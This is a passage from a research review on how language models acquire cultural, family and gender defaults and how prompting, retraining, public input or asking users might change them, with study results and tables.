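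### Written principles

Some developers also train models on written principles. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and has its Claude models judge and revise answers against principles such as choosing the least discriminatory response. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) argues that when the people who write a constitution belong to the culture that dominates the training data, the constitution may entrench that culture's values instead of correcting the model's lean toward them.

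The March 2026 study used 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen mainly because countries disagree on them. Claude Sonnet 4 answered each question five times at a temperature of 1. Across the questions, its answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86) and the Netherlands (0.85). The United States ranked 14th of 89 countries (0.77), and Libya ranked last (0.28).

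Pourdavood found answers more extreme than any national average on 31 of the 47 questions with enough valid answers. An answer counted as extreme if its 95% confidence interval, based on the five runs, lay entirely outside the range of 90 national averages. For example, Claude rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the highest national average was 9.02.

The measure compares one respondent's answers with national averages, so an answer can easily fall outside the range of every country. Anyone who answers 10 on homosexuality is also above every national average, and most people in the most permissive country probably give that answer. On whether respondents would object to drug addicts as neighbors, the two possible answers count as 1 and 2 and the national averages run from 1.01 to 1.64, so either answer would have put Claude outside the range. Pourdavood acknowledges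 that the ends of the scales may inflate the result. It would be fairer to compare Claude with the share of people who give the same answer. Claude also gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions, which is more telling because people in every country would disagree on such divisive topics.

To test whether these values are fixed, Pourdavood turned the questions into requests for advice, with and without a sentence saying the user was writing from one of 12 countries. Another instance of Claude Sonnet 4 placed each reply on the survey scale. Naming a country changed a reply's position in only a quarter of the comparisons with survey data, and 60% of those changes were toward the country's own average. The test doesn't show why such a light hint usually made no difference.

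Pourdavood acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of the constitution from that of the rest of training. Removing the system prompt left the answers almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.98 on the 33 questions answered both with and without it), which rules out the survey instructions as the source but doesn't rule out any part of training. A smaller Claude model gave similar answers, but it has the same developer and probably shares much of the same training.

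The study tested no other company's models. The models in Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's survey study were also permissive on the homosexuality question, and most came from other developers, so a model doesn't need Anthropic's constitution to give such answers. A proper test would train one base model twice, with constitutions from two different traditions and everything else the same. (Public input into constitutions comes up under "Ways to change a default".)

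### Western and Chinese models

In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) found that Western models consistently prioritized individualist values such as autonomy, while Chinese models favored relational ones such as harmony. They attribute the difference to "cultural imprinting", first in pretraining and then in training on human feedback.

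Comparing finished Chinese and Western models can show that they differ, but not where the difference came from. Their developers may use different training text, languages, examples and raters, and they work under different laws, any of which could produce the difference. The models within each group also aren't independent, since they may share much of their training text. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* adds that a developer's country isn't evidence that its model represents the values of the people there.

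In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether models' biases come more from pretraining or finetuning. They took two base models and trained each separately on both models' sets of worked examples, producing four combinations. Across 32 cognitive biases (errors of judgment, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality"), models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models trained on the same examples did.

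The same design would work with a Chinese and a Western base model. The preference for harmony would more likely come from pretraining if it depended on the base model, and from post-training if it depended on the examples.

### From open models to closed ones

Most of this stage-by-stage evidence comes from open models, many of them small. Outsiders can't repeat these studies on GPT or Claude without the training text and checkpoints. Closed models may also go through more rounds of training, with different raters and written principles, so a step that matters little in Olmo could matter a lot in them.

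Some open models are trained on answers from closed ones. The chatbot conversations that made Bhatia and colleagues' models more neutral contained answers from GPT-3.5, and some of the Olmo assistant's worked examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. When worked examples seem to give an open model a default, they may be passing on one that a closed model acquired some other way.

Some findings may carry over to closed models. In Ziaei's test, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also retained less of the variation among people for non-Western countries, although the test can't show at which stage they lost it. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post in which Engels and colleagues say that worked examples shaped Gemini's safety behavior, but cultural values may develop differently.

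### Which causal claims hold up

| Claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Worked examples can set a model's opinions | Experiment with the same base models and different examples |
| A starting model's values can survive training on preferences | Experiment with the same preference data and different starting models |
| Post-training narrows outputs | Comparison of stages within a model; the amount varies by task and model |
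| Word patterns in the text produce stereotypes | Correlation, with mixed results from changing the text |
| Pretraining exaggerates common social patterns | Plausible argument without a direct measurement |
| A constitution fixes one culture's values in place | Correlation within one company's models |
| Cultural imprinting explains the contrast between autonomy and harmony | Difference between two groups of finished models |

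The two experiments at the top measured opinions on public issues and rankings of single words. Neither measured who models assume lives in a household or how old they assume "a person" is, so applying the results to defaults about family and age is an inference.

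## Ways to change a default

People can change a default without knowing what caused it. A user can add a sentence to the prompt, a company can have its chatbot infer the user's culture, and a developer can retrain the model on different examples, ratings or principles. Any of these might shift the average answer, change how widely the answers vary, or alter only surface details such as names and food.

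### Three aims and one family question

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, distinguishes three aims that researchers often confuse. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot, "My mother is 78 and can't manage alone. Should she move in with me?"

- Several views in one answer (Overton pluralism): the reply gives the case for taking her mother in, for paid help in her mother's own home, and for a care home.
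- Adapting to a specified group or perspective (steerable pluralism): the woman adds that her family would see a care home as a disgrace. The reply works from there and discusses which room her mother could have and how her brothers could share the costs.
- Matching a population's spread of answers (distributional pluralism): in her country, say, 50% of adults would take the mother in, 30% would pay for help and 20% would choose a care home. If 1,000 users ask, about 500 replies recommend taking her in, 300 recommend paid help and 200 recommend a care home.

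Matching the spread makes sense for a simulated survey, and arguably for stories. It is an odd aim for advice, because what the woman hears would depend on chance. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that ordinary chatbots may already give several views to some extent, since long replies tend to mention a few perspectives.

A match also depends on whose answers are compared. An example from Wu and Bodhwani can be applied to the same question. Suppose 80% of older people and 20% of younger people think the mother should move in, and a model simulating them reverses the two figures. If the groups are the same size, the real and simulated averages are both 50%, but the model is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

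### Naming a country or a group

Cultural prompting is the easiest correction to try. In the 63-question survey study, it brought answers closer to the named culture, but they were still biased toward a few countries.

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, to answer as a typical human. Its answers landed among Catholic European countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers toward that country, but not far enough, and they varied much less than those of real people.

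*Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton thesis on eight models and eight countries, found that the effect varied widely between countries and between models. Answers that ended up closer to a country's position hadn't always moved in the right direction. (On a map with two scales, answers can get closer overall while moving the wrong way on one of them.)

A prompt can also name a demographic group. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini tested whether this makes models rate texts as members of the group do. They used 43,402 ratings from 971 people, who had judged how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were. Then 23 open models rated the same texts on the same five-point scale, with and without a profile giving one or two details, such as race and gender. The researchers compared each model's spread of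 ratings with the group's:

similarity = 1 − earth mover's distance ÷ 4

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and each loss of 0.25 means that the ratings are one step further off on average.

Without a profile, the models' ratings matched those of White and college-educated people best, and those of men and women equally well. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, who were in their sixties, while most assistant models were closest to the youngest, aged 18 to 24. A researcher who uses an assistant model as an LLM judge without giving it a profile will therefore usually get ratings closest to those of White people, college-educated people and young adults.

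Adding a profile to the prompt helped 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 assistant models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. Naming a group in the prompt moved the assistant models' ratings closer to that group's ratings for White people and men, but further away for women, Asian people and especially Black people. The largest move away was from Black women's ratings of offensiveness, at 0.087, or about a third of a step per rating.

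The reason becomes clearer from the average ratings, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group and task | Group's real difference from the average rater | Change in assistant models' ratings when the prompt named the group |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

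Naming Black raters exaggerated a real difference by about half. Naming women produced a difference that hardly exists in reality, and naming Asian raters moved the politeness ratings in the wrong direction.

An improved score doesn't prove that a model has accurate information about the group. The models gave emails lower politeness ratings than people did, and profiles tended to raise those ratings, which brought them closer to human ratings whether or not the named group differed from the rest.

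Users can also tell a model to leave out a detail, such as a character's gender. This has side effects (see "Whether a correction installs a different default").

### Changing the language

Prompting a model in another language can change its answers, even if the prompt doesn't mention a culture. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Lu, Song and Zhang tested this on ChatGPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They used a large set of psychological measures, collecting 100 answers in English and 100 in Chinese for each.

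When prompted in Chinese, both models put more weight on relationships and context. They were also more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" over one about "your future". Telling the models in English to answer as a Chinese person had a similar effect.

In this experiment, the average moved in the direction that earlier research on Chinese and American people would predict. But the experiment compared each model's answers in the two languages, which can't show whether the shift was the right size. Language is also only a rough guide to culture. Zhang points out that English is widely spoken in Singapore and Malaysia, where users might get advice that leans toward American individualism.

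If assigning a model a role has a similar effect to prompting it in another language, a developer might use the role and skip the translation. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested that shortcut with 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, eight models and 12 other languages. In one version, the model read and answered the question in the other language, and the researchers translated the answer back. In the other, the model answered in English "as a native speaker" of that language. In a separate test, the model had to choose one of three kinds of action, including "redirection", which covers options such as suggesting a compromise or asking somebody to mediate.

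| Version | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no role | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| English, native-speaker role | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| Other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

The role reduced confrontation by 1.8 points, about a third of the 5.3-point reduction from switching languages. It also changed the tone in a misleading way. The role-based answers had more positive and friendly words than those written in the other language, but had less attention to the other person's feelings and less help with planning what to do.

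In one case, a user's boyfriend answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's reply in Korean expressed hope that he wouldn't hear the feedback as an attack. Its reply in English, written as a "native Korean speaker", demanded that he take responsibility.

The main differences remained when Won and Hu reworded the role, kept only the closest translations, or used a second LLM judge. They didn't compare either version with advice from real Korean speakers, so the study shows the two methods aren't interchangeable, but not which one is more faithful.

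### New scenery, same plot

The 11,800 stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected show how much a prompt can change a story's surface details without changing its structure. The stories share a plot about a small town and its traditions, but the details differ by country. The typical American protagonist is a woman worn out by the big city. In a Ghanaian story, young people have forgotten the old dances because of smartphones and the lure of the city, so the protagonist teaches them at a festival. In Norwegian stories, girls meet forest spirits who warn of a threat to the village.

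There are exceptions. Some Indian protagonists want to leave the village to get an education, though many of them come back. But romance is almost absent everywhere.

These stories vary widely in cultural details such as fjords, olive trees and festivals, but very little in plot. The same could happen with families. A story set in Lagos could have Yoruba names and jollof rice and still be about a couple with two children. The evidence comes from one small model, though, and Rettberg and Wigers closely read only the stories from selected countries.

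### Asking for several answers

A user can also ask for variety without naming any culture. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) first measured how much variety people want by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants chose among four answers. Two expressed opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones, one was balanced, and one was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3.

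People's preferences varied widely within every country. Almost all the English answers from 21 models were secular and favored self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. That figure excludes cases where people chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it may understate how representative the models are.

When the researchers sampled four separate answers to the same request, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that prioritized security. They then asked for "four responses that represent diverse values" in a single prompt. The shares rose to 60% for tradition and 53% for security, although the prompt mentioned neither. Raising the temperature didn't reliably have this effect, since more randomness in word choice doesn't necessarily produce more variety in values.

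The prompt therefore widened the range of views, which shows that the models could write the missing answers. But the resulting mix isn't matched to any population. If one answer in each set of four is traditional, the traditional share is 25% whether the users are in Sweden or Egypt.

### Correcting the average and the spread separately

Simulating a population also requires representing different kinds of people in the right proportions. Abels and colleagues turn the answers of real World Values Survey respondents, on topics such as religion and authority, into short descriptions of each person. They then have a model answer a new question as each person and average the results over many people.

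In tests on 12 models and ten countries, the method predicted national averages better than naming the country did for most combinations, with the largest gains for countries such as Ghana. It also beat descriptions based on age, education and similar details. The method needs survey data from the country concerned, so it can extend a survey to new questions but can't replace one.

The simulated answers still varied too little. Raising the temperature T spreads them out, but it also pulls the average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second factor:

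new probability of answer r ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × e^(β × r)

The first part flattens the distribution. The second tilts it toward one end, with β chosen to restore the original average. In this invented example, T is 2 and the answers run from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Original | Flattened | Flattened and tilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 11% |
| 2 | 81% | 56% | 65% |
| 3 | 16% | 25% | 19% |
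| 4 | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| 5 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Average | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The researchers chose T for each question using people's answers to all the other questions. The adjusted answers varied about as much as people's did, but any error in the model's average for Ghana stayed the same size. The adjustment also needs a numbered list of answers, so it can't be applied directly to a story.

### Guessing the user's culture

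Chatbots can also adapt without being told anything about culture, by picking up cues such as the user's name. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested this with 900 popular first names from 30 countries. They introduced the user with "My name is …" and asked four open models for suggestions about food, clothing, rituals and traditions. A judge model then decided whether each answer favored a particular culture. The effect of a name is:

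name effect = share of answers favoring the culture with the name − share without any name

With Llama 3, including a Korean or Russian name in the prompt raised the share of answers favoring that culture by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names sometimes lowered the share for their own cultures. Averaged over countries and models, adding a name raised the share for clothing questions from 7.1% to 12.1%. Without a name, the models still favored some cultures, most often those of Japan and India.

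A model can easily be wrong when it guesses a user's culture from their name. A man with a Korean name may have grown up in Toronto, and people whose families are mixed or emigrated long ago may have names that have little to do with how they live. If the man asks what to wear to a wedding and gets advice about traditional Korean dress, he may not realize that his name prompted it. Some chatbots store details about their users, so a wrong guess could also affect later conversations.

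Names are also a weak cue for values. *Prompt and Prejudice* found that names influenced the models' answers, but less reliably than naming a country did. Even a correct guess about the country would say little about a person's values, because people within a country differ so widely, as Wightman and colleagues' European study showed. Whether a mother should move in with her daughter depends much more on the family than on the country, and the chatbot can ask what the family expects.

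### Training on survey answers

Prompts have to be repeated, while training can change what a model does when the prompt is bare. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. For each question, the training minimized:

loss = −sum over the options of (share of people choosing the option × log of the model's probability for it)

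This is lowest when the model's probabilities equal people's shares, so it rewards the model for reproducing disagreement.

On questions left out of the training, the average distance between the model's answers and people's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model. Changing only the temperature, with one setting for all questions, reduced the distance to 0.17, so more than half of the gain could have come from spreading the answers out. Temperature can't change which option is the most popular, so the rest of the gain suggests that the model also learned something about which answers are common.

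How well this carried over to other topics depended on how closely they were related. In a second experiment, the model lost its creative abilities after Jo trained it on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*. Training a model to match people's views on family could therefore make it worse at writing family stories.

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned survey answers into training examples that resemble advice. They had language models write realistic dilemmas for 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. Each dilemma was paired with one reply that fitted the respondent's views and one that didn't, which gave about 500,000 examples. They then trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

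The researchers tested these versions on 900 other dilemmas and compared the results with national scores from a study of middle managers. Training reduced the error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India), while a sentence naming the user's country reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%. People in India, Brazil and Japan also compared answers from the trained and untrained models. They picked the trained model's answer as more typical of their country about 66% of the time, though they saw only dilemmas on which the models differed strongly.

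The average moved, but the five versions of Llama remained much more alike than the five countries. They kept only about 18% of the variation between countries, or 30% when the researchers trained on worked examples instead of preference pairs. Much of the gain may be a shared shift away from Llama's starting point. Scoring the Indian version against Brazil's profile would help show how much of its gain is specific to India.

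Scores on gender equality hardly changed on average. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that matching the views of some countries, such as support for unequal rights to work, would conflict with existing safety training. Their data include such views wherever a respondent held them, so a developer who uses the data has to decide whether the model should learn those views.

### Preference data from several countries

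Collecting ratings from more countries doesn't help much if the answers being rated are all alike. If every reply to a question about caring for a 78-year-old mother recommends a care home, raters can't express a preference for taking her in.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by training Llama models toward traditional, secular, security-first and self-expression values in turn. When the candidate answers came from separate samples, the trained models beat the originals only about as often as chance, even if the samples came from 21 different models. When the answers came from the prompt for four diverse responses, the trained models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from each kind of data, but not whether people preferred the trained models.

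Meta then used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so developers can see how much those people disagreed. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama on this dataset, the model's answers came moderately closer to India's profile but no closer to Brazil's.

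Training can also teach a model to include several views in one answer. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined models representing different communities and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to cover the different views. Wu and Bodhwani found only four works that pursued this aim and checked the results against people's views, and none did so for a particular country or subgroup. A reply could therefore offer three views on the mother's care and still leave out the one most common in the user's country.

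### Principles from the public

Developers can also ask the public to help write a model's principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had 1,002 US adults propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and each rule received a score:

consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

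A rule with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81. One with 98% support in one group and 60% in the other scores only 0.59, although its average support is 79%. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the first rule would have entered the constitution. This scoring protects smaller groups, but it would exclude a rule about caring for one's parents if either group only weakly supported it.

The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The public version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and math. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. Since the models differed in their principles, this experiment is better evidence that a constitution affects behavior than the comparison of Claude with national averages. The researchers had no direct way to measure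 how closely the model followed the public's wishes. The method probably wouldn't widen the spread of answers, because it selects rules that people already agree on.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

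One project compared people's preferences with OpenAI's rules for model behavior. OpenAI decided to adopt some of the changes this comparison suggested and to defer or reject others. The project did not test whether the revised rules changed a model's answers. All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. The ranking model's earlier training had included data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the rules.

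In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in public feedback of this kind. It has also raised the possibility of offering several sets of defaults, each reflecting a different value system. That could serve people with conflicting values better than a single compromise, but somebody would still have to decide which set a user gets when the prompt doesn't indicate one.

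## Whether a correction installs a different default

Suppose a developer decides that a model's savings stories contain too many couples with two children, and trains it to write about other households. The new stories have a new mix of households, which users asked for no more than they asked for the old one. A skeptic could argue that nothing has really been fixed:

1. A model often has to fill in details that the request leaves open.
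2. Any rule for filling them in produces some distribution of results.
3. No distribution is neutral by every reasonable standard.
4. So a correction replaces one default with another.

The argument that a correction installs a different default doesn't apply when the text leaves no detail for the model to fill in. In the rewriting study by Kotek and colleagues, GPT-4o changed "the husband" to "her husband" although the main character was called Eli. A corrected model would leave the phrase unchanged, which requires no default.

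Requests for stories and advice usually leave some details unspecified. To correct one default without installing another, a developer needs a way to avoid choosing a replacement. The model could ask the user, leave the detail out, vary it, or follow what it knows about the user's circumstances.

### Asking the user

Dunivin and colleagues propose a version of asking that they call bias negotiation. They contrast it with the usual approach, bias mitigation, in which developers measure differences between groups in a model's outputs and train the model to reduce them. Under that approach, a developer is safest releasing a model that avoids the subject of identity, because a wrong guess about someone's identity is easier to notice than the diffuse harm from ignoring it.

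In one example, a parent describes a child's behavior and asks what to do next. Gender affects how teachers and clinicians interpret a child's distress, and how readily they suspect autism or ADHD. A model that ignores the child's gender may repeat their mistakes while appearing objective.

In bias negotiation, the model considers which identities might matter, tells the user what it is assuming and why, and asks for missing information. It also says where it is uncertain or where people's values conflict, and invites the user to correct it. For example, if a woman asks whether her 78-year-old mother should move in with her, the model might say it has assumed that the family would accept paid care, and ask whether that is right.

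Dunivin and colleagues interviewed several public chatbots to see whether they can do this. The chatbots could describe group tendencies as probabilities and invite correction, but they sometimes avoided hard trade-offs, applied principles inconsistently, or resorted to general talk about fairness. The interviews are better evidence of how chatbots discuss identity when a researcher raises it than of what they do when a user asks for a savings story.

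Asking the user for missing details works well for advice, where one question about the family may be enough, but less well for stories. The savings story leaves open the heroine's age, household, country, religion, job and adviser, and somebody who wants 300 words won't answer six questions first. If a program is generating 10,000 stories overnight, nobody is there to answer. The model therefore still needs a rule for which details to ask about and a default for the rest. A question can also contain a default, as when "Does she live alone or with her husband?" omits households that include grandparents.

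### Leaving the detail out

When a text doesn't need a detail, such as the cook's religion in a recipe, omitting it is probably the best default available. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, this lowers ρ, the share of texts that reveal the detail, but doesn't necessarily change q, the spread of values among the texts that still reveal it.

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) found a case of this in stories about talking animals. They gave six models a line in which an animal of unspecified gender announces, "I must go to the river," and asked them to continue the story from its arrival in up to three sentences. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the place (river, farm, kitchen or store) and the sampling temperature, and collected 50 stories for each combination, 23,800 in total. They then used software to identify the pronouns that referred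 to the animal.

In the table, "no gender" covers stories that call the animal "it" and stories that only repeat its name. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
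| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The models gave the animal a gender in 43% of stories, and made it male in 95% of those. The researchers' university, the University of Washington, reports that singular "they" appeared in about 3% of people's stories and only twice in the models'.

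The human figures come from 1,327 people, many of them readers of the data journalism site The Pudding, who completed almost the same line. All of their stories were set at the river, so the fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories. There, 65.6% of the animals had no gender, 31.6% were male and 2.8% were female. People therefore wrote female animals nearly five times as often as the models did. (The study's figure of six times compares people's river stories with the models' stories in all four settings.)

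Male animals were only a fifth less common in the models' river stories than in people's (31.6% compared with 39.8%), while female animals were four-fifths less common. If neutral wording had replaced male and female animals in proportion, a quarter of the remaining gendered animals would still have been female, or about 8.7% of all the models' river stories. The actual figure was 2.8%, so either neutral wording mostly replaced female animals or the models leaned more toward male ones for some other reason.

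### Did safeguards remove the female animals?

Finkley and colleagues "speculate" that developers use neutral wording to counteract known gender bias. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, called this "our hypothesis" in the university's announcement and added that researchers can only "poke at" such models from the outside. GeekWire, a technology news site, however, reported as a finding that safeguards designed to reduce bias had erased female characters.

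The experiment can't confirm the hypothesis because it didn't compare any model with and without the suspected safeguard. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers had not built safeguards for them. A safeguard meant for stories about doctors and nurses could carry over to bears, but that would need separate evidence.

Some of the results fit the hypothesis poorly. If neutral wording reduced the number of female animals, models that used less neutral wording should have had more female animals. Gemini and GPT-5.1 used it least, yet fewer than 2% of their animals were female. Olmo used it most, and when it did give an animal a gender, it chose female almost as often as people did. With only six models, this isn't enough to reject the hypothesis.

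"It" is also ordinary English for an animal, so a model could have learned this usage from its training text. The narrowing described under "Where the defaults come from" could then have strengthened it. In stories set at the river, birds had no gender in 64% of people's stories and 99% of the models'. For dogs, the models used neutral wording less often than people did (36% against 43%), which is odd if a general safeguard caused the neutral wording. Narrowing doesn't explain everything either, since people made rabbits male more often than neutral, while the models did the reverse.

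Researchers could test this hypothesis using Olmo 3's public checkpoints. It would look much stronger if the base model wrote more female animals and they disappeared during post-training. Further tests could then identify which examples or rewards were responsible.

Whatever the cause, the results are a reason for caution about correcting a default by leaving a trait unstated. A developer who checked only how often the river stories had a male lead would see a lower figure than in stories written by people and might count that as progress. Telling a model to leave gender out may have a similar problem, because its old default can return wherever it fails to follow the instruction.

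Finkley and colleagues recommend spreading genders more evenly across characters instead of relying on neutral wording. That would be a different default, with equal shares as its reference distribution.

### Varying the detail

A model that varies a detail still needs a target frequency for each value. For example, a hypothetical developer who wants to vary the households in stories for one country considers three targets.

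| Household | Original stories | Country | World | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Couple without children | 10% | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| Parents and children | 75% | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Extended family | 5% | 5% | 35% | 25% |

There is a reasonable case for each target. Readers in the country would recognize the national shares. World shares give equal weight to a family in Lagos and a family in Oslo, which makes sense if the model serves both. Equal shares make every kind of household familiar to readers, but they depend on which kinds someone chose to list.

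The targets can't all be met, since extended families can't make up 5%, 35% and 25% of the same stories. The conflict can also be put as a single number, the total variation distance used earlier for survey answers. Between the country and the world it is:

½ × (30 + 15 + 15 + 30) = 45 percentage points

Any set of stories must therefore be at least 22.5 points away from one of these two targets, and a set halfway between them is 22.5 points away from both.

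Variation that is defensible for a prompt like "a soldier" can also be a mistake when the prompt has already settled the detail, as "a German soldier in 1943" does. In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini image generator for German soldiers from the Second World War, or for America's founders, received pictures of people of several races. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Unlike in the case of the animals, the developer confirmed that a correction was the cause.

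### Following the user's context

If a model adapts its answers to the user's circumstances but knows only their country or age group, it must still choose a default target for everything else, because people within those groups differ.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) provides an unusually explicit example. Its benchmark, KIDBench, tests how models answer children aged 7 to 11 on subjects such as bullying, self-harm and family conflict. In one part, the system prompt places the child in China, India, Nigeria or Pakistan. An LLM judge then scores how well each answer fits the country, using a list of rules the researchers compiled from sources such as the Cultural Atlas (an online guide to cultures) and UNICEF.

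One rule for China instructs the judge to penalize answers that coach a child to defy or directly confront parents, and to prefer ways of speaking up that let everyone save face. In one KIDBench prompt, a child says that Dad yells over every little thing, even a dropped fork, and asks whether that is okay. An answer suggesting that the child calmly tell him the yelling is frightening could lose points under this rule.

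The China list still requires a firm response to abuse, self-harm and danger, and Arif and colleagues checked every rule against general child-safety requirements. But a child may not describe abuse clearly at first. The researchers examined 65 answers, given without any country rules, to prompts in which a family member might be causing harm. About a quarter sent the child to a parent or relative without any qualification, and only 31% explicitly recommended an adult who wasn't involved. A rule that discourages confrontation therefore also needs to direct the child to someone else they can tell.

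Many Chinese parents may well expect deference, but the rule turns that common expectation into an instruction about what to say and applies it to every child the system prompt places in China, including one whose parents want to be told when they are wrong.

Arif and colleagues also used that instruction in training. They had six models write answers, revised the answers using the judge's criticism, and kept 22,097 that received top marks on every measure. They trained a model called KIDLlama on these answers, then trained it further with rewards from a smaller copy of the judge. KIDLlama's answers for China scored 4.96 out of 5 for cultural fit.

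Three people from each country also compared KIDLlama's answers with those of Qwen 3.6 27B, the strongest of the other models. For China, they preferred KIDLlama's answers 64% of the time and Qwen's 21%, and called the rest ties. But the raters worked from the same cultural guidelines, so their choices partly measure whether the answers followed the rules. For Nigeria, two raters preferred KIDLlama's answers about 60% of the time, while the third preferred them only 6% of the time and called most pairs a tie. Arif and colleagues don't claim that the ratings validate each rule, and they say the disagreement suggests that no country has a single cultural standard.

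The lists also don't follow every local norm. The rules for India protect respect for elders but have the judge reward pushing back on the saying that boys don't cry. Both choices seem sensible, but an instruction to "follow the local culture" isn't enough to determine them.

### When the norm and the person disagree

*Whose Norms?* tests what models do when a cultural expectation conflicts with what someone wants. In one scene, a guest at a dinner in India is expected to wait for the host but would rather start while the food is hot. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. In some versions, both people prefer to ignore the norm.

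Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often. Mistral 7B almost always followed the norm, even when both people wanted otherwise. Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models gave younger people slightly more freedom and held older people slightly more to the norms, as a traditional reader might expect.

The models allowed personal preferences to override the local norm more often in Western and Latin American settings than in the Middle East, North Africa and most of Asia. They also applied the norm more strictly to people from the country where the scene was set than to foreigners. So a model that adapts to the user's country may also change how readily it accepts her disagreement with that country's norms.

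The researchers asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in similar scenes and what was socially appropriate. Participants agreed least about scenes set in their own country. The models were therefore most rigid in roughly the situations where people disagree most. This is consistent with the European survey study, which found wide variation within countries.

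Choosing the most common human answer didn't solve this. Some models matched the majority well, but the variation in their answers was a poor guide to which scenes divided people. The highest correlation between a model's variation and people's disagreement was 0.24. Telling the models to answer as a person of a given country, age and gender improved some models and made others worse.

The test has only two options per scene, which rules out the compromises people often make, such as a guest quietly asking the host whether to begin. GPT-4o also wrote the personal preferences specifically to clash with the norms, and real preferences may clash less often. The results show how models resolve a forced conflict but are weaker evidence about ordinary advice.

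### Different can still be better

None of the four alternatives removes every default, so the skeptic is mostly right about details left open. But the skeptic concludes only that a corrected model has a different default, which would be true of any correction that worked. The new default could still be better than the old one.

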